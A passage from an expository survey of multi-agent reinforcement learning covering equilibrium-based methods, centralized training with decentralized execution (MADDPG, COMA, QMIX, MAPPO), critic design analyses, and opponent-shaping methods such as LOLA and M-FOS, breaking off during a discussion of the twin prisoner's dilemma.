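The extensive-form game is the general model of games with alternating moves. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) presents it as the main alternative to the stochastic game. Players make successive choices along a tree and receive rewards at the end. Positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. In a turn-taking corridor game, a second mover who sees the first move can match it every time. If the second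 mover cannot see the first move, its two possible positions belong to one information set, and the game is equivalent to the simultaneous version.

PettingZoo, a widely used software library of multi-agent environments, has a related interface called the agent-environment cycle. Agents act one at a time, the environment updates after each action, and each agent receives its observation and the reward it has accumulated since its last turn. This makes explicit who moves when, what each agent has observed by then, and which action came just before a reward. In Littman's soccer game, the random order of execution decides who gets a contested square. The stochastic game includes that draw in its transition probabilities, but the agent-environment cycle can represent it as a separate step. If the agents are supposed to act simultaneously, the designer has to hide earlier moves from agents that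 act later in the cycle.

### Nash-Q and the choice of equilibrium

Assuming the worst makes little sense when interests overlap. A minimax-Q learner in the corridor would plan for a partner bent on mismatching, and would toss a coin. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the worst case with an equilibrium:

Vᵢ(s) = Nashᵢ( Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·) )

The Q-values of all n agents in state s form a payoff table. The learner finds a Nash equilibrium of that table and uses its own payoff at that equilibrium as the value of the state. It has to estimate every agent's Q-values, so it needs to observe the others' rewards as well as their actions.

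Nash-Q is guaranteed to converge only if every payoff table that arises during learning has one of two features, as Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*. One is a joint action that gives all the agents their highest payoff, as in the corridor. The other is a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent gains by deviating and none loses if others deviate. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a saddle point, so with no memory in the state, Nash-Q would learn to defect. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of natural games that meet this condition, other than purely cooperative and purely competitive ones, and noted that a designer can hardly check it in advance. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also gave a counterexample to one step of the original 1998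 proof and repaired the proof with stronger assumptions.

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q in two grid games that violated the conditions of its convergence proof. It still always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents using Nash-Q were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents using single-agent Q-learning. Even when only one agent used Nash-Q, both did better than when neither did.

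The failures in the second game point to the problem of equilibrium selection, which more training data cannot fix. Suppose two corridor agents both know the payoff table perfectly, but one calculates the equilibrium in which both go left and the other calculates the equilibrium in which both go right. Each plays its part correctly, yet they fail to coordinate every time. Shoham and colleagues observed that the agents would need an "oracle" to pick an equilibrium for them, and that it is then unclear why they should use learning to coordinate. Littman, who wrote several papers on games with partly shared interests, said in 2019 that it was still not clear that this general case "can be meaningfully solved".

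### What it costs to include everyone

The joint table for seven agents with six actions each has 279,936 entries per state. A team that made ten decisions a second would need almost eight hours to try every joint action once in a single state. In Nash-Q, each agent keeps a table for every agent, so each stores nearly two million entries per state. A neural network can estimate values without storing a table, but its estimates for the many joint actions that the team has rarely or never tried are guesses.

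An agent may also lack the observations it needs. A trading program can see a competitor's prices but usually not its profits, which rules out Nash-Q in its basic form. Computing an equilibrium can be very hard even with a complete payoff table.

### Is equilibrium the right goal?

In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a challenge to this whole line of work, together with replies from computer scientists and economists. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers kept proving that some learning rule converged to equilibrium without saying why anyone should want that. They separated five aims that the field had run together:

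- to use learning as a way of computing equilibria
- to describe how people, animals or organizations learn
- to find out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another
- to design a team of agents that learn to work together
- to design one agent that earns a high reward among others.

They argued that equilibrium is not a goal in itself for the last two aims. Members of a team cannot abandon the algorithm their designer gave them, and a single agent should be judged by its reward. In the single-agent case, they described the task as designing an agent for an environment whose main feature is the kind of agents in it. This again treats the other agents as part of the environment, but as agents that may learn and respond.

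They had no more sympathy for ignoring the others, which they thought justified only when the others' behavior is stationary. But one of their examples shows that recording everyone's actions is not enough. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column player: left | Column player: right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row player: up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row player: down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player one point more than up, whatever the column player does, so a joint-action learner will choose down under any forecast. The column player learns to answer with left, which earns the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player persisted with up, an attentive column player would learn to play right, and they would earn 3 and 2. The joint-action learner misses this because it assumes its present moves do not affect the column player's future ones. Shoham and colleagues concluded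 that learning in such settings cannot be separated from teaching.

How much this matters depends on how often the same players meet. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) agreed that there had been "a rush to equilibrium", but pointed out that in a large population with random, anonymous matching, a player will rarely meet the same opponent again soon, so it gains almost nothing by teaching and can just respond to current behavior. They also rejected another of the challenge's examples, that equilibrium players never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. In their view, the test is whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium, regardless of how the winner played.

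Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, questioned whether agents can learn to predict one another at all. He cited a theorem he had proved with Dean Foster about players who know their own payoffs but only the range from which their opponents' payoffs are drawn, and who optimize perfectly given their forecasts. With positive probability, at least one player never learns to predict the others and play never converges to an equilibrium. If the range is narrow enough, this is certain. The difficulty is that each player's attempts to learn change the behavior that the others are trying to learn.

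The theorem does not cover players who optimize only approximately, and Young described simple rules that lead to equilibrium. In one, regret testing, an agent picks a mixed policy at random and plays it for a fixed number of rounds. If some single action would have done better by more than a small margin, the agent draws a new policy. Otherwise it keeps the old one. When both players in a two-player game follow this rule with suitable settings, they are close to equilibrium almost all the time, although neither has a model of the other. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proved that agents that see only their own payoffs can converge to equilibrium in purely competitive and purely cooperative stochastic games. So one can accept equilibrium as the goal without giving every agent's action a place in the model.

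Equilibrium methods are most clearly useful for computation, the first of the five aims. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* describes most of these methods as ways to calculate equilibria, because they require more coordination and computing than self-interested agents would naturally undertake. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, similarly presents multi-agent algorithms as tools for computing equilibria in strategic games with imperfect information.

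Stone (2007), a designer of soccer-playing robots, replied bluntly in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*. He granted that a match between two teams of eleven is formally a game. But each player makes continuous choices ten times a second with incomplete information, and he saw little hope of finding any equilibrium with the methods of the day. His own players had learned how and where to pass against particular opponents without an explicit model of their likely behavior. Shoham and colleagues had written that there was no prior reason to expect single-agent techniques to carry over to multi-agent problems, and Stone answered that there was no prior reason to expect them to fail either, and that they could still be useful as a first attempt.

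## The case for training together and acting separately

Joint-action methods need information that agents often lack once deployed, but the designer may have all of it during training. Robot teams and game-playing programs, for example, often learn in a simulator, which holds every agent's position, observations and actions. Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) uses this information to train policies that each take only one agent's observations as input. The designer then deploys only the policies.

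The idea behind centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) is older than reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) traces it to research on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, which worked out a plan for the whole team and then gave each member a part. Amato describes CTDE as the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning, although to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. He uses the term for any training that relies on information or coordination the agents will not have when they act.

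### The team problem

CTDE fits most naturally with a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a stochastic game in which all the agents receive the same reward and none of them necessarily observes the state. It changes the stochastic game in three ways:

- Each agent i has a set Oᵢ of possible observations.
- A function O(a, s′, o) gives the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o when the joint action a leads to state s′.
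- One reward function R(s, a) replaces the separate functions Rᵢ.

Agent i's history hᵢ lists its own past actions and observations, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The joint history h contains all the agents' histories. The team's problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return.

A standard example is Dec-Tiger. Two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. At each step, each agent can listen or open a door. The team loses 2 points for listening, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door, the team earns 20 points. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice can be fairly sure the tiger is there, but does not know what its partner has heard.

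If the agents could pool their observations, one controller could choose both actions, which would make this a single-agent problem. If each agent could see the whole state, the designer could compute the best joint policy and give each agent its part. Neither approach works in a Dec-POMDP, because a joint policy usually makes one agent's action depend on what another has observed. The number of possible policies also grows very fast. An agent with three actions and two possible observations has 31 possible observation histories over five steps, which gives it more than 600 trillion deterministic policies.

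### A critic with everyone's actions

In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates future reward and an actor, the policy, learns from those estimates. Since only the actor is needed at deployment, the critic can use information that the actor will never have. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built this into an algorithm called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent i has a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where x contains all the agents' observations and possibly more of the state. Its policy uses only its own observation oᵢ. In the version for policies with random choices, the policy's parameters θᵢ move in the direction

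∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) ]

Here J is the agent's expected return, and ∇ log πᵢ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. The update raises an action's probability in proportion to the critic's value for it. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, MADDPG instead uses deterministic policies and follows the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. If a slightly sharper turn would raise the critic's value, the policy shifts towards sharper turns.

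Including all the actions deals with the moving target that independent learners face, because the state and the joint action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever policies produced the action. MADDPG can therefore keep old steps in a replay memory without tagging them by stage of training. (This is exact only for the full state s. If x omits part of the state, the hidden part may still depend on how the agents have been behaving.)

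The value of a joint action still changes when the policies change. MADDPG trains its critic towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ) and recomputes the next actions a′ from recent copies of all the policies every time it reuses a step. It therefore requires access to those policies as well as the record of past actions.

Lowe and colleagues also argued that learning from sampled rewards gets harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of N agents votes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if all of them vote 1. Every agent should become more likely to vote 1. But the estimated gradient is zero after any round without a reward, so a single round's estimate points the right way with probability 0.5^N, which is 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. They state the result for a team that earns 1 for any unanimous vote, but their proof covers only the version given here.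 If unanimous 0s also earned the reward, the true gradient would be zero at the starting point, so there would be no right direction for the estimate to match.

An agent's reward can vary even when its own action stays the same, because the reward also depends on the other agents' actions. "Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments" predicted that a critic that takes those actions as input would remove most of this variation. In a task where one agent had to direct another to a landmark, the second agent reached it in 84% of episodes with the paper's algorithm, MADDPG, and 32% with the single-agent version.

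### Credit for one agent's part

When a team shares one reward, an agent cannot easily tell how much of it was due to its own action. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which appeared at about the same time as MADDPG, uses the central critic to work this out. It replaces Q in the policy update with an advantage for each agent:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(h, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

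The sum runs over all the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed. It is the team's expected value if agent i had resampled its action.

Suppose an agent helps half the time and idles the other half. Given what its teammates are doing, the team's return is 10 if the agent helps and 9 if it idles. The baseline is 9.5, so helping has an advantage of 0.5 and idling has an advantage of −0.5. With Q alone, the update would strengthen helping by 10 and idling by 9 each time they occurred, and the difference would emerge only over many samples. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update, because the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

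### Splitting up a joint value

Q-learning has no separate actor to keep after training, so value-based methods need another way to get from a joint value to individual decisions. Value decomposition networks (VDN) represent the joint value as a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Each agent's network computes Qᵢ from that agent's history. During training, the algorithm adds up the outputs, compares the total with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. A single Qᵢ doesn't have to predict any actual return, since only the total has to fit. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ.

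QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q(h, s, a) ≈ f(Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ); s)

A "mixing network" computes f, and its weights depend on the state s. QMIX keeps those weights at zero or above, which makes f monotonic, meaning that raising any Qᵢ never lowers the joint value. If each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the team's combined action therefore also has the highest joint value, so the agents don't need to search every combination of actions or use the mixing network at deployment.

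Monotonic mixing assumes that an agent can rank its actions without knowing what the others are doing at that moment. This assumption fails in a small game from *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), where one agent chooses the food for breakfast and the other chooses the drink. The last two columns give the fits with the lowest squared error when all four combinations are equally common.

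| Breakfast | Payoff | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest monotonic function (QMIX) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cereal and milk | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Pickles and vodka | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cereal and vodka | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pickles and milk | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Cereal is a better choice than pickles with milk but a worse one with vodka. If the food agent's network gives cereal the higher value, a monotonic function cannot give cereal and vodka a lower joint value than pickles and vodka. If the network gives pickles the higher value, the function cannot give pickles and milk a lower joint value than cereal and milk. So no choice of individual values and non-negative weights can reproduce the payoffs.

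The error is harmless here because cereal and milk still rank highest, but it matters in the climbing game, where the best joint action is for both players to choose a. If all nine joint actions are equally common, the closest sum ranks c highest for both players, as independent learners do. The closest monotonic function also fails to rank (a, a) highest.

Later methods loosen the restriction. Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look poor, so the mixing network can represent the good ones accurately. QPLEX, in its general form, can represent any joint value for which the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint action, including the one in the breakfast game.

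### MAPPO, and taking turns to learn

MADDPG has fallen out of use. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that newer methods such as MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) often perform better, but that the central critic is now widely used. MAPPO is independent PPO with a single central critic, V(h), which estimates the team's future reward from every agent's history instead of one agent's. The agents calculate advantages and clip their policy updates as in independent PPO.

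Amato also counts a much simpler technique as CTDE. The designer freezes the policies of all agents except one and lets that agent learn until it stops improving, then moves on to the next. Each agent therefore learns with fixed partners, and if no agent can improve any further, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Agents that learn separately may settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose both players in the climbing game start with c, which earns them 5. The first player to learn switches to b, which raises the payoff to 6. The second then also switches to b, which raises it to 7. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they never reach the 11 they would earn if both chose a.

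### Does the central critic help?

Researchers had credited central critics with better cooperation and more stable training. Lyu and colleagues tested both claims mathematically. They compared two ways of training the same decentralized policies, one with a central critic Q(h, a) and the other with a separate critic Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent, and assumed that all the critics had finished learning and were accurate for the current policies. An agent's own critic then equals the central critic averaged over everything that the agent cannot observe:

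Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The policy update multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on the agent's own history and action. The expected result is the same whether the averaging happens before or after this multiplication, so Lyu and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of critic give the same expected policy gradient.

In the climbing game, for example, a central critic can learn that the players earn 11 when both choose *a*. But if the partner chooses at random, the values used to update a player's policy for *a* still average −6.33, the same as an independent learner's estimate, so *c* again looks better. In experiments, both central and independent critics led the agents to settle on *c*. Hysteretic learning does better in this game, even though it uses no information about the partner.

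The central critic also makes the individual updates noisier. In the breakfast game, suppose the drink agent tosses a coin to choose between milk and vodka. The food agent's own critic gives cereal a value of 1.5 in every update. The central critic gives it 3 when the partner chose milk and 0 when it chose vodka, which also averages 1.5 but varies between updates. COMA's baseline does not remove this variation. If the food agent also tosses a coin, the advantage of cereal is 1.5 with milk and −0.5 with vodka, whereas the agent's own critic would give a steady 0.5. Lyu and colleagues proved that the variance of the policy gradient with a central critic is always at least as large as with decentralized ones. Differences in what the partners have observed add to this variance in the same way.

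This contradicts the reason Lowe and colleagues gave for expecting a central critic to help, at least for policies that choose at random. Their voting game lasts only one step, so a perfect central critic returns the reward itself. With ten agents, the estimated gradient still points in the right direction in only one round out of 1,024. A perfect decentralized critic values a vote of 1 at 1/512, the chance that the other nine agents all vote 1, and a vote of 0 at 0. Its estimate points in the right direction whenever at least one agent votes 1, or in 1,023 rounds out of 1,024.

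But each agent's critic first has to learn that 1/512, and unanimous votes are just as rare during that learning. The theorems leave out this problem by assuming that the critics are already accurate. Lyu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and see the difficulty of learning accurate critics as the main practical reason to use central ones. In the breakfast game, a central critic learns the four payoffs from a few samples and never has to revise them. A decentralized critic has to average over many breakfasts to learn that cereal is worth 1.5. If the drink agent then starts choosing milk 90% of the time, the correct value becomes 2.7, and until the critic catches up, its updates are biased towards the drink agent's old behavior.

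The choice is therefore between a critic that is more accurate during training and one that gives steadier updates. Lyu and colleagues expected the central critic's accuracy to matter most in cooperative tasks with a moderate number of agents. Its input grows with every agent added, and so does the potential noise in the updates, so they considered decentralized critics the better starting point when scale is a concern. Amato, a co-author of the analysis, notes that its equivalence result depends on all the agents using the same algorithm and updating at the same time. Independent agents that a designer trains together meet this condition, but agents from different owners may not.

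### Critics that use only the state

A simulator can also give the critic the true state. Many central-critic methods, including the original COMA, have used the state in place of the agents' histories, since a state is usually much more compact than a joint history. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can bias the policy gradient, so that even a perfectly trained critic can push the policies in the wrong direction.

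Dec-Tiger shows why. It has only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if they have heard one report for each side. Lyu and colleagues calculated that a state-only critic values listening at −18.175 in either state, whatever the agents have already heard. Now suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. It is there with a probability of 99.9%, and opening the right-hand door earns 19.93 on average. Listening once more and then opening that door is therefore worth 17.93. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for this as well, which leaves out the cost of listening.)

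The state-only critic is wrong by about 36 points because it gives one value to situations in which the agents know very different amounts. Hearing where the tiger is doesn't change the state, so it doesn't change the critic's estimate, and the critic gives the agents no reason to give up reward for information. Amato expects agents trained this way to open a door at once, without listening first.

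The bias is small when an agent can act well on its latest observation alone. This is true of many StarCraft scenarios, where distant units rarely affect what a soldier should do. Lyu and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed because such tests are popular. For other tasks, they recommend a critic that takes both the joint history and the state, Q(h, s, a). Its average over the possible states is the correct value for each history, so it adds no bias. In theory, its updates are at least as noisy as those of a critic that uses only the history, but it is often easier to learn, and they found that this usually outweighed the noise.

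### Who can train together

All of these methods depend on access to the other agents during training. A company that builds a fleet of warehouse robots has this access, but a trading firm cannot record what its competitors observe, and a carmaker cannot look up the policy of the driver in the next lane. VDN, QMIX and COMA also assume that the agents share a reward. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, so their rewards can differ, but its basic form still requires every agent's observations, actions and policy.

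Lowe and colleagues relaxed the last of these requirements by having agents learn approximate models of one another's policies, which they did by predicting recorded actions from recorded observations. In the task where one agent directed another to a landmark, agents with these models succeeded as often as agents with access to the true policies, even though some of the models were quite inaccurate. Learning such a model still requires the other agent's observations, however, and a rival's observations are usually as private as its policy.

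A designer can train with simulated rivals or people instead. The critic then learns the value of acting alongside them, and the policies may fit them too closely. Lowe and colleagues saw this risk particularly in competitive games, where a policy can become strong by exploiting its training opponents' habits and then fail when the opponents change. They trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for every episode, so that no agent could rely on facing one fixed opponent. These agents generally beat agents with a single policy, but the researchers had trained all the opponents themselves.

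Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralized critics as the default when no joint training phase is possible. An agent that has to learn during deployment, among people or other companies' programs, can learn only from its own observations, actions and rewards, unless it can observe or infer more about the others.

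## The case for modelling the others as learners

An independent learner treats changes in its partners' behavior as something that happens to it. Often it is the cause, because the partners are adjusting to what it does. A learning-aware agent takes this into account by considering how its behavior changes what the others learn. (Policy regret, a yardstick for learners, reflects the same concern, since it allows for how the others would have reacted to a different policy.)

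In the game that Shoham and colleagues used to connect learning with teaching, an ordinary learner playing as the row player settles on "down" and gets a payoff of 2. It could have got 3 by continuing to play "up" until the column player learned to play "right".

### Anticipating one learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this kind of teaching into an update rule, LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for their expected returns. A "naive learner" is an independent learner that treats θ₂ as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises its own return:

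Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent instead maximizes the return it will get after its partner's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

If the partner's step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The added term is the partner's change of policy multiplied by what that change is worth to agent 1. Agent 1 can influence it, because the partner's step depends on θ₁. Taking the slope with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

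Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which the ordinary gradient drops, combines how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes with how far agent 1 can redirect that change. (Foerster and colleagues left out one further effect, that θ₁ also alters ∇₂V₁.)

In the teaching game, let p be the row player's chance of playing up and q the column player's chance of playing right. Their expected payoffs are V₁ = 2 + 2q − p and V₂ = 1 − p − q + 3pq. The slope of V₁ in p is −1, so a naive row player lowers p. A LOLA player adds 2 × 3 × η to that slope, where η is the column player's learning rate, because each unit of q is worth 2 to the row player and each unit of p raises the column player's slope by 3. With η = 0.5, the total is +2, so the LOLA player raises p. Once p passes one third, the column player starts to raise q.

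If η is below 1/6, the LOLA player gradually shifts to playing down, as a naive learner does. It counts only the benefit from the column player's next step, and when η is this low, that step is too small to make up for the payoff the LOLA player gives up to influence the column player's learning.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players receive −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

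Naive learners and LOLA agents both had enough memory to discover that cooperating earns more than defecting against tit-for-tat. Two naive learners still learned to defect, averaging −1.98 per round over 50 runs. This is probably because their partners started with random policies, which hardly rewarded cooperation. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for the naive pair. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled play, the LOLA pair averaged −1.17 and the naive pair again averaged −1.98.

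Separate runs compared the possible pairings, with the learner's score first:

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule its partner uses. A naive learner also gains from having a LOLA partner, though less than the partner does. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which models its partner as a LOLA agent. It scored −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA scored. They therefore saw no sign of an arms race towards ever deeper modeling.

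LOLA also helped in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. LOLA agents reached it in 98.8% of cases, while naive learners kept adjusting to each other's latest strategy. One explanation is that LOLA agents anticipate that exploiting an opponent now will leave them open to exploitation after the opponent's next update.

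The extra term requires the partner's policy parameters and reward function, and an assumption about its learning rule. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the requirement for the partner's parameters in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners collected coins regardless of color. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own color about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from observed actions, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from ignoring color.

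*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) examined whether the shaping term is needed to sustain cooperation as well as to start it. Its agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could take the other's decision-making into account. Naive learners with random starting policies learned to defect. When they started close to a policy of cooperating with cooperators, pairs of naive learners and pairs with the shaping term both cooperated at first, but the policy was stable only with the shaping term.

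### Treating the other's learning as one long game

LOLA looks a single small step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, called it "myopic" and proposed M-FOS, which plans over a long series of the partner's updates. M-FOS places the original game inside a larger one, the meta-game, whose steps are whole episodes:

1. The agent observes both players' current policies, or a record of recent play.
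2. It chooses the policy it will use for the next episode.
3. The players play that episode, and the agent's total reward in it counts as the reward for one step of the meta-game.
4. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the cycle starts again.

An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then learns which sequence of policies yields the most total reward over many episodes (100 in the simplest games). It needs neither second derivatives nor the partner's rewards or learning rule.

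M-FOS keeps the partner in the environment. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the meta-game as an MDP whose state can include every player's policy parameters. The partner's learning rule is then part of the transition function, so a partner that learns by a fixed rule no longer makes the problem non-stationary. Seen this way, a naive learner errs by including the partner's current policy in its environment but leaving out how the partner learns.

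In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. A player that always defects cannot average less than −2, so the naive learner would have done better by always defecting than by learning. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating. It then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion, which makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives most of the benefit to the extortioner. The naive learner kept adapting to a policy that M-FOS was about to change.

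M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, which suggests that LOLA is easier to exploit than Foerster and colleagues had found. But Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimizers and reported the better result for each pairing. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects networks, found the winning strategy. With PPO, the other optimizer, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

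Later work has tried to make shaping practical in larger games. M-FOS uses one network to choose policies and another to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) merges the two into a single recurrent network, which plays a series of episodes as one long trial and learns from the total reward. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses this simpler design with agents built on large language models.

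A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, returns to changing the policy update itself. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula from Duque and colleagues that replaces agent i's advantage Aᵢ in the PPO update with

Aᵢ* = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k) ] · Aⱼ(t)

The outer sum covers the other agents j, the inner sum covers earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The term in square brackets measures how well things have gone for agent i so far. The formula favors actions that benefit the others if things have gone well, and actions that harm them if things have gone badly.

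For example, suppose an action costs agent i 0.5 and gives its partner 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the bracket is +2, the modified advantage is +0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the bracket is −2, it is −1.5. The rule works with more than two agents and without a full view of the state, though each agent still has to estimate the others' advantages. (Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate through ordinary training with varied partners, with no shaping term at all.)

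### Partners that are also learning-aware

The LOLA update assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but can lead to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA beat a naive learner by 0.94 to −0.97, because it went straight and the naive learner learned to swerve. Two LOLA agents each modelled the other as a learner that would swerve, and they averaged −85.96, compared with about 0 for two naive learners.

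*COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. It also notes that LOLA can move agents away from a stable outcome where naive learners would settle, because the extra term may not be zero there. Second-order LOLA assumes a first-order partner, so it is wrong when its partner is also second-order. COLA instead looks for a pair of update rules that are each correct given the other.

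Lu and colleagues avoided the regress by training two M-FOS agents together. Each agent learns in the meta-game without differentiating through the other's update. As they acknowledge, this is still independent learning, now in the meta-game, and it is just as sensitive to its starting point. They therefore trained each agent against naive learners first and gradually replaced those with M-FOS partners. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and −0.01 in chicken.

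Another approach is to let agents read each other's policies. An agent can learn very little from another agent's neural network weights, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents policies as readable source code. A language model reads the partner's program, writes a program in response, and revises it using game scores and software tests.

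Lin and colleagues' method builds on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can inspect one another. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a theorem in logic implies that two FairBots will cooperate. Lin and colleagues replaced the proofs with a language model's judgment. Their method solved several coordination games and a foraging task on a grid, but it requires partners that disclose their code.

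### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that LOLA and its successors usually assume the other agents are not learning-aware. To predict partners that are also predicting it, an agent has to include itself in its model of the world.

Their agents therefore reason about universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every possible history of the agent's own actions and of its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. It covers the agent's policy, the other agents, their learning, and the rest of the world. The difference from an ordinary Bayesian agent, which reasons about environments ν, lies in what counts as evidence. After history h, an ordinary agent predicts that action a will lead to percept e with probability

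P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

where w is the weight it gives to each hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues' "embedded" agent uses

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

The weights in the second formula also depend on a. An embedded agent that considers an action gives more weight to universes in which it would take that action. If another agent runs similar software, it tends to act the same way in those universes.

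### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. The twins choose at the same time, so neither can affect the other's move.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent's choice does not change q, so:

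- cooperating earns 2q
- defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

Defecting is better by one point for every value of q.

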